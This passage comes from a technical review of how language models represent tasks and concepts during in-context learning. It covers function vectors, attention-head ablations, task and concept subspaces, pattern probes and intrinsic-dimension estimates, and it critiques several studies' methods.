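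$$\mathrm{CIE} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{t}_{\ell j}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect. If "small" has a probability of 0.05 in the shuffled run and 0.15 after the replacement, the effect is 0.10. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect over prompts and tasks, took the heads with the highest averages, and added up their mean outputs for each task:

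$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{t}_{\ell j}$$

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, but their outputs differ between tasks. The set contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, most of them in early-middle layers. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "short").

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them to the last token's state about a third of the way through each model. They used only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so the percentages below are roughly the share of that ability the vector restores. The percentages are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation.

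| Model | Layer | Shuffled examples | With function vector | Query alone | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 39% | 91% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 33% | 91% | 7% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 52% | 97% | 8% | 84% |

On 34 further tasks, adding the vector gave 46% accuracy in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B when the models were given only the query. Adding the average of the whole state instead gave only 10% in GPT-J on the first six tasks, so a few heads provide a much cleaner task signal than the whole state. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When Todd and colleagues added it to GPT-J on openings such as 'The word "x" means', the model produced the antonym 46–68% of the time, compared with 0–3% without it.

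Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. If it worked only by raising the scores of likely answers, it should still work close to the output. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers nonlinear computation in later layers, as expected of a task feature that the model has yet to apply. Under the logit lens, the antonym vector decodes to words that suggest the task, such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", but the vector for capitals decodes to possible answers, such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To check whether these words account for the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built another vector for each task that favours the same 100 words as the original. For antonyms, the new vector's accuracy was 5%, compared with 48% for the original. For capitals, it was 58%, compared with 83%, so part of that task feature may well be a list of candidate answers.

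Some function vectors can be combined by adding and subtracting them. For lists of countries, Todd and colleagues added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J give the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples. The same method failed for antonyms, where it was right in 7% of cases, compared with 25% with ten examples.

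It's unclear how general these results are. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effect varied substantially between models.

### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

Causal indirect effect ranks heads by how much they help, but it doesn't identify what each contributes. A model classifying film reviews has to answer with "positive" or "negative" and choose the right one, and it can fail at either step. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads that perform these two steps. Task-recognition heads favour the set of labels as a whole, and task-learning heads favour the label that fits the input.

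Their scores start from the unembedding vectors of the labels, the directions along which a state raises each label's logit. Let *P* project onto the space that these vectors span. For a head with output *a*, the scores are

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^{*} \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{y^{*}} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $u_{y^*}$ belongs to the correct label and $u_{y'}$ to a wrong one. TR measures how much of the output lies in the label space at all, and TL how strongly that part favours the correct label.

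Yang, Cho and Inoue used seven classification datasets with eight examples per prompt, and reported their main results for Llama 3 8B. Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell too. Removing the top task-learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model usually still answered with a label but chose the wrong one more often.

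A head that scores well on task recognition pushes towards the labels by definition, so the first result isn't surprising. In a second test, the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts so that nothing linked texts to labels. Removing task-learning heads then hardly affected performance, but removing task-recognition heads still severely reduced it. When the researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as "0" and "1", removing the task-recognition heads had little effect. These heads therefore seem to depend on which labels the prompt uses, even though they overlap more between datasets than task-learning heads do.

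For the steering test, they summed each group's outputs and added them to prompts without examples. The task-recognition vector restored classification accuracy to about the level reached with examples, and the task-learning vector helped less. But when the model had to write a short positive or negative film review, another language model gave the highest ratings to reviews written with the task-learning vector. Review writing has no fixed set of labels to recognise, so it depends more on linking the instruction to suitable text. The makeup of the "task feature" may therefore vary with the kind of task.

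The task-recognition heads lie deeper in the model than the task-learning heads, although one might expect a model to recognise the task first. Task-learning heads attend mostly to the query and could extract its meaning early, while task-recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples. But the TR score only measures output that already lies along the directions of answer words. A head that represented "this is sentiment classification" in some other form would score low, so the score may favour late layers.

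### Separating inputs, then aligning them with the labels

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) is a companion study by some of the same authors. It tracks the hidden state at the last token through the layers and measures two properties. Separability is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the correct label from the state. Alignment is how closely the direction separating the classes matches the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors.

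Hidden states can be perfectly separable without being aligned with the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors. Suppose positive reviews produce the state (0, 1) and negative ones (0, −1), while that difference points along (1, 0). A probe then separates the classes perfectly, but the model's output step gives both labels the same score for every review. The paper proves that separability sets an upper limit on the model's accuracy, which the model reaches only if the states are also aligned.

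In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Without examples, separability was almost as high, but accuracy was about 80 points lower. The examples therefore mainly align the model's existing distinction between positive and negative reviews with the words the task calls for, and do little to help it make that distinction.

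Separability and alignment depend on different attention heads. Previous-token heads attend to the preceding token. Induction heads attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token and copy them, so at the last arrow they can copy the answers that followed earlier arrows. Removing the top 10% of previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 81% to 33%, mainly by reducing separability. Removing the same share of induction heads lowered it to 3%, destroying alignment but leaving separability mostly intact. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy at 79%. Adding the induction heads' outputs at layer 30 of 80 to prompts without examples raised accuracy substantially, as adding a function vector does.

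Features seem to form before the prediction, as Lad and colleagues propose, but the boundary isn't where they put it. On one set of film reviews, "negative" first appeared among the top words in the states' main directions of variation at layer 21 of 80, only about a quarter of the way through. The early layers also build a feature of the input, its sentiment, rather than of the task. The information that the examples add is already partly a prediction, because it points towards particular output words.

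### A subspace of tasks

Classification gives the labels away in the examples. For a task such as "give the antonym", the answer is usually a new word, so a measure based on a fixed set of labels can't describe the task feature. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define task vectors without reference to outputs. For each task *k*, they average the states over many long contexts and subtract the average over all tasks, which leaves a vector $\theta_k$. They then test whether the state after *t* tokens is roughly a mixture:

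$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \ge 0,\quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k} = 1$$

The term $\mu_t$ is the average state at that position, and $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token. For three tasks, the possible mixtures form a triangle with one pure task at each corner.

Yan and colleagues first trained small transformers on artificial data, such as sequences of rolls from one of three biased dice. Early in a sequence, the state lay inside the triangle, and it moved towards the correct corner with more rolls. The weights β closely matched the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each die given the rolls so far, and the match was closer in later layers.

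They then looked for the same pattern in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 word tasks from Todd and colleagues. In every model except Gemma 3 4B, the share of the state's variation that lies in the task subspace peaked at mid-depth. With more examples, the states moved towards the corner for their task. When an unnatural rule altered the query or the answer, the states stayed nearly at right angles to the subspace. "Mid-depth" is a loose term here, since the example Yan and colleagues illustrate is layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

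Yan and colleagues tested whether the subspace matters by removing it from the states, but only in the small transformers. In the middle layers, this removed 84–211% of the benefit that context gave on the main training tasks (above 100%, the model does worse than if context had given no benefit) and at most 13% on new tasks. Removing a second subspace, at right angles to the first, erased 85–100% of the benefit on new tasks and only 2–4% on the main ones. A small transformer can thus represent a familiar task as a mixture of known ones and handle an unfamiliar task with different directions. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the pretrained models is only observational.

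Most of the movement in these experiments happens as the text gets longer, at one and the same layer. Lad and colleagues' claim concerns refinement from one layer to the next, and more examples could sharpen a task feature even if a single layer computed it. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask when several layers would do better than one. In their theory, each layer extracts a few numbers from the examples and adds them to a growing function vector:

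$$\Phi_{\ell+1} = \Phi_\ell \oplus \varphi_{\ell+1}$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the new numbers $\varphi_{\ell+1}$ are appended to the old ones. In a comparison of deep and shallow models allowed to extract equally many numbers in total, depth helps only if what one layer extracts changes what the next should extract. If the possible tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, this never happens, so one layer works as well as many.

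Extra layers help if the tasks form a tree. A binary tree with three levels of branching has seven branching points, but the path to any one task passes through only three. A three-layer model can check one per layer, using each result to choose the next, while a single layer limited to three measurements has to choose them all in advance. Small transformers that Raj and Reddy trained on this problem performed as the theory predicts, and patching confirmed that the function vector in intermediate layers controls what later layers extract. A language model might do something similar by first recognising a prompt as translation and then identifying the language, but their experiments don't test this.

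### Why one wording works and another fails

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at giving antonyms for the same set of words can differ by a factor of four depending on how the prompt is worded. If the model had one representation for antonyms, it ought to do equally well with any wording. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. Previous studies had found that function vectors come from largely different heads in the two cases, so function vectors alone can't be the shared representation.

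Yang, Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and found that some heads write words that describe the task. On antonym prompts, one head in layer 13 and another in layer 17 favour words such as "opposite" and "reverse". A head in layer 16 favours "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital and "companies" when it asks who makes a product. Across 17 tasks, 73% of these lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. The criterion is lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

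Patching gives better evidence that the heads matter. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that worked and inserted the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from prompts with descriptions and from prompts with examples worked about equally well, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't produce the capital. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance across tasks, so for some tasks the model must represent most of the necessary information elsewhere.

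On prompts the model answered incorrectly, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. Inserting stronger outputs corrected some of the answers. After this change, more of the later retrieval heads also favoured the correct answer, which suggests that the task feature works by steering those heads towards the required attribute.

Other failures come from a competing task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended answer is the car's maker, Dodge. But the second pair also fits "name the country", and the model answered "America". Ambiguous pairs weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. The state may be stuck between two corners of Yan and colleagues' triangle, though neither study tested the connection.

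### What a single vector can't express

Inserting one vector works well for antonyms and capitals, but this partly reflects the choice of tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper's main theoretical result as showing that an added vector can express only rank-one predictors, which map every input to a multiple of a single output direction.

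The reason is easiest to see in a model reduced to one step of linear attention, which compares the query *x* with each example input $x_i$ and adds up the example outputs $y_i$ in proportion:

$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Take two examples of the task "copy the input", (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1). With both in view, the formula returns any query unchanged. Now merge them into a single example by adding the inputs and adding the outputs, which gives (1, 1) → (1, 1). The prediction becomes

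$$\hat y = (1, 1)\,\big((1, 1) \cdot x\big)$$

and the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce (1, 1). One merged example can't keep the two cases apart.

Antonyms don't all lie in the same direction from the original words, yet inserting a single antonym vector works. This is probably because the layers after the insertion can already produce antonyms, so the vector only has to select that ability. Using a single vector should be more limiting when the mapping is new and the model has to learn it from the examples.

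Xiong and colleagues identify a second limit, which follows directly from how attention works. When examples are present, a head divides its attention between them and the rest of the prompt. Let *w* be the share that goes to the rest, *u′* the output the head would have without the examples, and *b* what it takes from them. Then

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

The examples add a term *b* to the head's output, but they also scale the query's contribution down to a fraction *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.25, and *u′* along some direction is 8 for one query and 4 for another. With the examples, the outputs are 2 + *b* and 1 + *b*, which differ by 1. Adding a fixed vector to 8 and 4 leaves a difference of 4, so no fixed vector reproduces both outputs.

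Their method, the Task Operator, therefore stores an average *w* and *b* for every head and applies both to new queries. They tested it in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks, ranging from translation to the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH500. On nearly every task where examples helped at all, it beat task vectors, function vectors and two other methods that don't require training. Task vectors recovered much of the benefit of the examples on simple tasks, but fixed vectors failed when the answer required several steps of reasoning about the input. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the operator acts in all layers and at many tokens, whereas a task vector acts at one token in one layer. The places where the operator mattered most were few and differed from task to task, so no single layer would suit all tasks.

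### Where a vector works and where the model builds it

The best layer for inserting a function vector isn't necessarily the layer where the model finishes working out the task, because the vector sums the outputs of heads from several layers, and the experimenter then adds that sum to a single layer.

The task-vector method saves and inserts the state at the same layer *L*. As *L* increases, the saved state contains more of what the examples imply, but it also increasingly reflects the dummy query. A state from a late layer may already favour "purple", the answer for plums. Inserting the state later also leaves fewer layers to incorporate the new query, corn, and find its colour. The best layer balances these effects, and accuracy can fall after it even if the task feature is still intact or improving. This fits Agarwal's result that a state copied in the middle layers can replace the relation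 without replacing the country.

Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts, where the best layers to edit aren't necessarily those that causal tracing identifies. One could test whether a task feature develops gradually by saving the state from each layer up to, say, layer 12 and inserting each one at layer 12. A steady rise in accuracy with the depth of the source layer would be evidence of refinement, while a sudden jump would suggest that a few heads in one layer produce the feature. Part of a rise could still be an artefact, because a state from layer 3 differs from those that layer 12 normally produces, even when both represent the same task.

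## Concepts and rules inferred from context

Examples such as "hot → cold" select an operation that a model can usually perform already, and a function vector can select it too. A prompt can also require a model to infer which thing a description refers to, or which pattern a row of words follows. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models produce the right word for a description, such as "raisin" for "dried grape". *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses abstract patterns written in ordinary words, such as "cat dog dog cat" for ABBA. Both studies compare representations layer by layer and also remove parts of the model or of its states, to check whether the layers where a feature stands out are also the ones the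 model depends on.

### A subspace of concepts

In the first experiment, each prompt contains up to 48 example pairs, such as "a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe", and ends with a new description and an arrow. The descriptions cover 1,854 everyday objects. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, gave the right word or a listed synonym 75% of the time with one example pair and 88% with 24. The results below are for this model unless another is named.

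Xu and colleagues saved the state at the last arrow for each description and first found the principal components at every layer, the directions along which the states vary most. They kept enough of them to account for 95% of the variation, then measured how far the directions from two layers overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of *k* directions, so the overlap is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap between layers is low until about layers 36–40, meaning the main directions keep changing. After that, it stays high almost to the end. As with CKA, nearby layers inevitably overlap somewhat, but this is equally true of the early layers.

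The second step looks for what layers 38 to 79 have in common, using generalized canonical correlation analysis:

$$\min_{G,\{W_\ell\}} \sum_{\ell} \lVert G - X_\ell W_\ell \rVert^2, \qquad G^{\top}G = I$$

Each row of $X_\ell$ is the state for one description at layer *ℓ*, and $W_\ell$ selects *r* directions at that layer. The method chooses the directions so that the projections onto them, $X_\ell W_\ell$, match a single table *G* as closely as possible at every layer. The directions can differ between layers, provided that the concepts keep the same arrangement. To set *r*, Xu and colleagues shuffled the concepts 500 times, separately at each layer, and kept only the dimensions that agreed across layers better than chance. This left 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, which they call the conceptual subspace.

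All the descriptions in the set belong to the same task, so centering the matrices removes what the states share because of the task. The remaining variation distinguishes a raisin from a crepe. The subspace is therefore closer to an entity feature than to a task feature, although the model infers the entity from a description instead of being given its name.

### Patching, removing and isolating it

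Any state can be split into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. Suppose that the two parts have the values 5 and 2 in an intact run, and 1 and 7 in a run with a corrupted prompt. The interventions then produce these states:

| State | Inside the subspace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 5 | 2 |
| Corrupted run | 1 | 7 |
| Corrupted run after patching | 5 | 7 |
| Intact run after ablation | 0 | 2 |
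| Intact run after isolation | 5 | 0 |

Patching tests whether the part of the state inside the subspace is sufficient, and ablation tests whether it is necessary, as they do for whole states. Isolation tests whether the model still works without the rest of the state. As a control, Xu and colleagues repeated each intervention with random subspaces of the same dimension.

They corrupted a prompt by replacing the descriptions in the worked pairs, the words in those pairs, or the final description with mismatched text. The effect of a patch is the share of the lost log-probability that it restores. If corruption lowers the probability of "raisin" from 0.8 to 0.05, a patch that restores 90% of the lost log-probability raises it to about 0.61.

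| What is corrupted | Largest share restored | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the worked pairs | 91% | About layer 40 |
| Words in the worked pairs | 88% | About layer 40 |
| The final description | 98% | About layer 42 |

All three figures are far above those for random subspaces. The patch for the final description also remains effective at later layers, still restoring 82% at layer 78. Xu and colleagues conclude that the information from the worked pairs passes mainly through the subspace at mid-depth. But the subspace is defined only from layer 38 up, so the peak at layer 40 is near the start of the range they could test.

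The patch may also work for a simpler reason. It comes from a run in which the model is about to give the right word, so it may carry the answer itself, and restoring the answer repairs the output whichever part of the prompt was corrupted. The 91% shows that by the middle of the model, the identity of the inferred concept is mostly inside the subspace and later layers can use it. This doesn't establish that the subspace contains what the model learned from the worked pairs. The patch becomes much less effective at layer 79, which suggests that the final layers express the answer partly along other directions.

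In another test, they took the difference between two concepts from a prompt with one set of worked pairs and added it to a prompt with a different set. They first aligned the two subspaces with an orthogonal map fitted on other concepts. At layer 44, adding the difference shifted the log-odds between the two words by about 17. A shift of that size would turn odds of 3,000 to 1 for "raisin" over "crepe" into odds of about 8,000 to 1 for "crepe". The effect was nearly as large as for a difference taken from the same prompt, so the concepts are arranged in much the same way whichever worked pairs the prompt contains.

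Isolation discards 7,012 dimensions, yet it preserved almost all of the model's performance at most layers and did damage only near the last ones. Ablation was most harmful at layers 44–45 and 77–78, where it lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1. A drop of 1 would reduce a probability of 0.8 to 0.29. Performance didn't collapse under ablation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundancy or compensation. Attention is a likely source of compensation, since the tokens of the description keep their own states and later layers can retrieve the information from them again. Ablation did less harm when the prompt contained more worked pairs. Xu and colleagues see this as part of the evidence that the model relies on the subspace more robustly, but a model that relied on it more should lose more performance when it is removed.

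The random subspaces are a weak control. They have as many dimensions as the conceptual subspace, but the method for finding the conceptual subspace favours directions along which the states vary a lot. A random subspace of 1,180 dimensions contains only 14% of a state's squared length on average. Comparing subspaces that account for equal amounts of variation would be more informative.

The subspace's size also affects the comparison with smaller models. In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual subspace or better, and Xu and colleagues infer that small models rely on more diffuse representations. But the conceptual subspace in that model has 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains 75% of a state's squared length on average. This may partly explain why random subspaces did as well, though it can't explain why one would do better.

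The subspace appears at different depths in different model families. As in the 70B model, it begins halfway through Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 16 of 32 in both. In the Qwen2.5 models, it begins 78–89% of the way through, at layer 50 of 64, 22 of 28 and 32 of 36. If a stable arrangement of concepts marks the end of feature building, then feature building ends much later in Qwen than the midpoint that Lad and colleagues propose.

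### Heads that help build it

Xu and colleagues also patched the output of one attention head at a time. When they corrupted the worked pairs, the heads with a significant effect were concentrated in layers 17–40, and those before layer 38 attend mostly to the descriptions, arrows and words in these pairs. When they corrupted the final description, the heads with a significant effect were mostly in later layers. One group, at roughly layers 33–42, attends to that description, and another, at layers 79–80, probably helps turn the concept into a word.

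To measure how much a head contributes to the subspace, the researchers projected the head's outputs onto the subspace and compared the squared size of this projection with that of the whole state's projection. In the early to middle layers, the heads that mattered for the answer wrote more into the subspace than other heads, and in directions closer to those of the final representation. For heads below layer 38, this comparison uses the subspace of layer 38, assuming that their outputs stay in the residual stream up to that layer.

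The relevant heads span 24 layers, almost a third of the model, and each head tends to contribute a smaller share in larger models than in smaller ones. Many heads seem to build up the feature gradually, rather than one component writing it all at once. This doesn't show that each layer improves on the previous one's result, because heads in different layers could also add unrelated pieces of the same description.

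### One pattern in two vocabularies

A probe can mistake the words that express a rule for the rule itself. If it is trained on "cat dog dog cat" labelled ABBA, it may only learn to associate the label with "dog". Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the same patterns in two vocabularies with no words in common, such as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other.

Their probes had to distinguish six patterns: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. Each prompt contained two complete instances of one pattern and the first three words of a third instance. Each vocabulary had 20 prompts per pattern. Every pattern has four words, so a probe can't tell them apart by length.

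Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on one vocabulary, tested it on the other, then did the reverse and averaged the two accuracies. A probe that has only learned which words go with which label fails on the other vocabulary, so success requires directions that represent the pattern in the same way for both. This is a stricter check than a control task with random labels, because it also rules out cues from the words' meanings.

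The probes read each layer's update instead of its state:

$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$. A probe on the full state could find the pattern even at layers that do nothing with it, because the contributions of earlier layers stay in the residual stream. Subtracting the incoming state leaves only what the layer adds.

In Qwen3 8B (36 layers), the probe for the pattern was most accurate in the middle layers, where a second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did comparatively badly. Zhang and colleagues plot both accuracies without giving exact figures, and report the same broad trend in Qwen3 4B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, though the Gemma results are noisier. The heights of the two curves aren't comparable, because the second probe has different classes to choose from and its training and test prompts come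 from the same vocabulary. Its low accuracy also doesn't mean that the model has lost the word, which may still be in the residual stream from earlier layers.

The accuracy for the pattern needs a different baseline from the obvious one. With six patterns, random guessing is right one time in six. But the three visible words of the last instance already exclude four of them:

| Visible words | Pattern if A comes next | Pattern if B comes next |
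|---|---|---|
| AAB | AABA | AABB |
| ABA | ABAA | ABAB |
| ABB | ABBA | ABBB |

A probe that used only the repetitions among these three words would be right half the time. To do better, it needs information about whether A or B comes next, which the complete instances provide. This information is the model's prediction, expressed without reference to particular words. An accuracy well above 50% would therefore indicate that the middle layers add information about the next word as well as about the rule, and the probe can't distinguish a feature stage from the start of a prediction.

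A probe can read the pattern just as well from the update of a layer that cancels the feature for ABBA, because that update is the negative of the feature. The middle layers could plausibly be doing this. Zhang and colleagues compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream and found similarities near or below zero in the middle of Qwen3 8B, which they interpret as writing new information and erasing old. Patrawala and colleagues had also found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other. The peak therefore shows where the pattern is easiest to read from a layer's update, whether the layer is adding information about the pattern or removing it.

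### Removing layers and composition-oriented heads

To test whether the middle layers matter, Zhang and colleagues skipped one layer *s* and measured how much the update of a later layer *ℓ* changed:

$$D(s,\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar C_\ell - \tilde C_\ell^{(s)} \rVert}{\lVert \bar C_\ell \rVert}$$

Here $\bar C_\ell$ is the later layer's average update in a normal run, and $\tilde C_\ell^{(s)}$ is its update without layer *s*. If the normal update has a length of 10 and the two differ by a vector of length 4, the disturbance is 0.4.

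In all five models, skipping a middle layer generally disturbed later updates more than skipping one of the outermost layers. The same was true of skipping the layer only while the model processed the prompt, so later tokens must use something that the middle layers added to the prompt's states. A more targeted test, subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, gave similar results.

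This seems to contradict Lad and colleagues, who found that models tolerate the loss of a middle layer well but not the loss of the first. They compared final predictions, whereas *D* measures changes inside the model. If later layers compensate for a missing one, their updates have to change, so a large disturbance can leave the prediction almost unchanged. The test also favors late layers, because skipping one can disturb only the few layers after it. But compensation doesn't explain why skipping the first layers should cause so little disturbance.

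The second removal experiment targets attention heads. Zhang and colleagues ranked them by how they interact while the model writes answers to GSM8K problems. They reduced each head to one number per generated token, the length of its output vector. For every pair of heads, they estimated how well the two numbers at one token predict the two numbers at the next, then divided this information into parts. Redundant information is available from either head alone. Synergistic information requires both, as in the exclusive-or example, where one bit alone is no help in telling whether the two differ. A head's score is the average over all its pairs:

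$$S(h) = S_{\text{syn}\to\text{syn}}(h) - S_{\text{red}\to\text{red}}(h)$$

The first term measures synergy that remains synergy from one token to the next, and the second measures redundancy that remains redundancy. Heads with a high score are called "composition-oriented" and those with a low score "preservation-oriented". In Qwen3 8B, the composition-oriented heads are concentrated in layers 11–23. The score is at most an indirect sign that a head combines features, because the length of a head's output indicates how much the head writes but not what it writes.

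They then removed more and more heads from all but the first and last layers and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell faster when they started with the most composition-oriented heads than when they started with the most preservation-oriented ones. Removing the composition-oriented heads first usually also lowered accuracy faster than removing heads in a random order. One version of the paper describes a crash of "up to 400 percent", which can't refer to accuracy, so the order of the curves is more useful than the size of the gap.

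The ranking probably picks out important heads, but perhaps mainly because it selects middle layers, whereas a random order draws on heads from almost every depth. Removing equally many random heads from layers 11–23 would show whether the score predicts a head's importance better than its layer alone. The experiment also doesn't test the rule feature, because the probes detect patterns such as ABBA while the ablation measured success on mathematics problems. The only link between the two results is that they involve similar layers.

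### Whether the middle layers compress or expand

Zhang and colleagues found that the states have a lower intrinsic dimension in the middle layers, which they interpret as a sign of compact, rule-like representations. Xu and colleagues found that the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation rises sharply in those layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, earlier found a peak in intrinsic dimension at intermediate depth. These results do not necessarily conflict, because they concern two different quantities and three kinds of input.

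Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a point can move without leaving the set of points around it. For a crumpled sheet of paper it is 2, although the sheet fills a three-dimensional space. One can estimate it from the distances between neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a distance *r* grows like $r^d$, so if $r_k$ is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour,

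$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

If the 20th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 1.07 times as far, the dimension is about 10. The estimators in these papers are more refined, but they use the same kind of ratio.

The number of principal components needed to describe a set of points shows how many straight directions the whole set extends along. A wire bent through 50 directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point on it can only move forwards or backwards, but describing the whole wire can take up to 50 components. So the concepts could spread out along more directions in the middle layers while nearby states vary in fewer ways.

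That resolves the conflict between Xu's result and Zhang's, but Cheng and colleagues measured the same quantity as Zhang and colleagues and found a rise. Here the inputs differ:

| Study | States | Measure | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of 10,000 text passages | Intrinsic dimension | Peak |
| Xu and colleagues | Last arrow after descriptions of objects | Principal components | Sharp rise |
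| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 30 generated tokens for each of 50 mathematics problems | Intrinsic dimension | Dip |

The choice of estimator is probably not the cause. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two estimators, one of the type that Zhang and colleagues used and one that the method of Cheng and colleagues extends. The two agreed closely in six small models at every layer except the initial token vectors. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) also reproduced the peak on ordinary text, using 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

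A more likely explanation comes from Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, who varied how many different words the texts ended in. They used 10,000 passages at a time, ending in anything from a single noun to 10,000 different ones. In early and middle layers, the nearest neighbours of a state are almost all states of the same word. If each word occurs more often than the number of neighbours the estimator looks at, the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. Otherwise it describes how words differ from one another. With *N* states and *k* neighbours, the switch begins at

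$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

different words, if all are equally common. The formula fitted Qwen3 8B at every neighbourhood size they tried. The effect can even reverse a comparison. Nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, equally often.

Zhang and colleagues had at most 1,500 states and used 20 neighbours, so the switch would come at 75 different tokens. Answers to mathematics problems probably contain more than that, but they also repeat some tokens, such as digits and "the", dozens of times, so the estimate probably mixes the two regimes. Cheng and colleagues used passages that ended at the 20th word, whatever it was, so their final words varied far more. In the late layers, states of the same word are less tightly grouped, which could raise the estimate for mathematics answers at the end of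 the model and make the middle look low by comparison. This wouldn't explain why the early layers are also higher. Computing both measures on the same states would settle the question.

It may also be unwise to read much into the exact values. According to Osman and colleagues, recent work has shown in theory and in experiments that common estimators don't track the true dimension of a representation. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) extends such theoretical results from image models to transformers.

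In five models with 32 layers each, Cheng and colleagues found that the peak usually began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. It was absent in untrained models and when the researchers shuffled the words. Probes for grammar and meaning reached their best accuracy during the peak and then stayed about as accurate, while sentence length became harder to decode. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the process "does not gradually refine representations" but goes through a phase transition. This is the most direct challenge to the word "refinement" in the feature-stage hypothesis. But a transition that takes about 13 of 32 layers is hard to distinguish from a gradual process, and the rise in probe accuracy would fit either description.

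### Puzzles grouped by the action they require

Rules can also apply to things other than words, such as the coloured grids in the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). A solver sees a few pairs of grids, has to infer how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 such puzzles from three kinds of building block. The layout determines what the grid contains, the selector picks out certain objects, and the action changes them. In one puzzle, the layout is a hollow rectangle with coloured markers around it, the selector is "objects inside the rectangle", and the action is to colour them green. Each puzzle also belongs to one of 16 broader concepts, such as "inside and outside".

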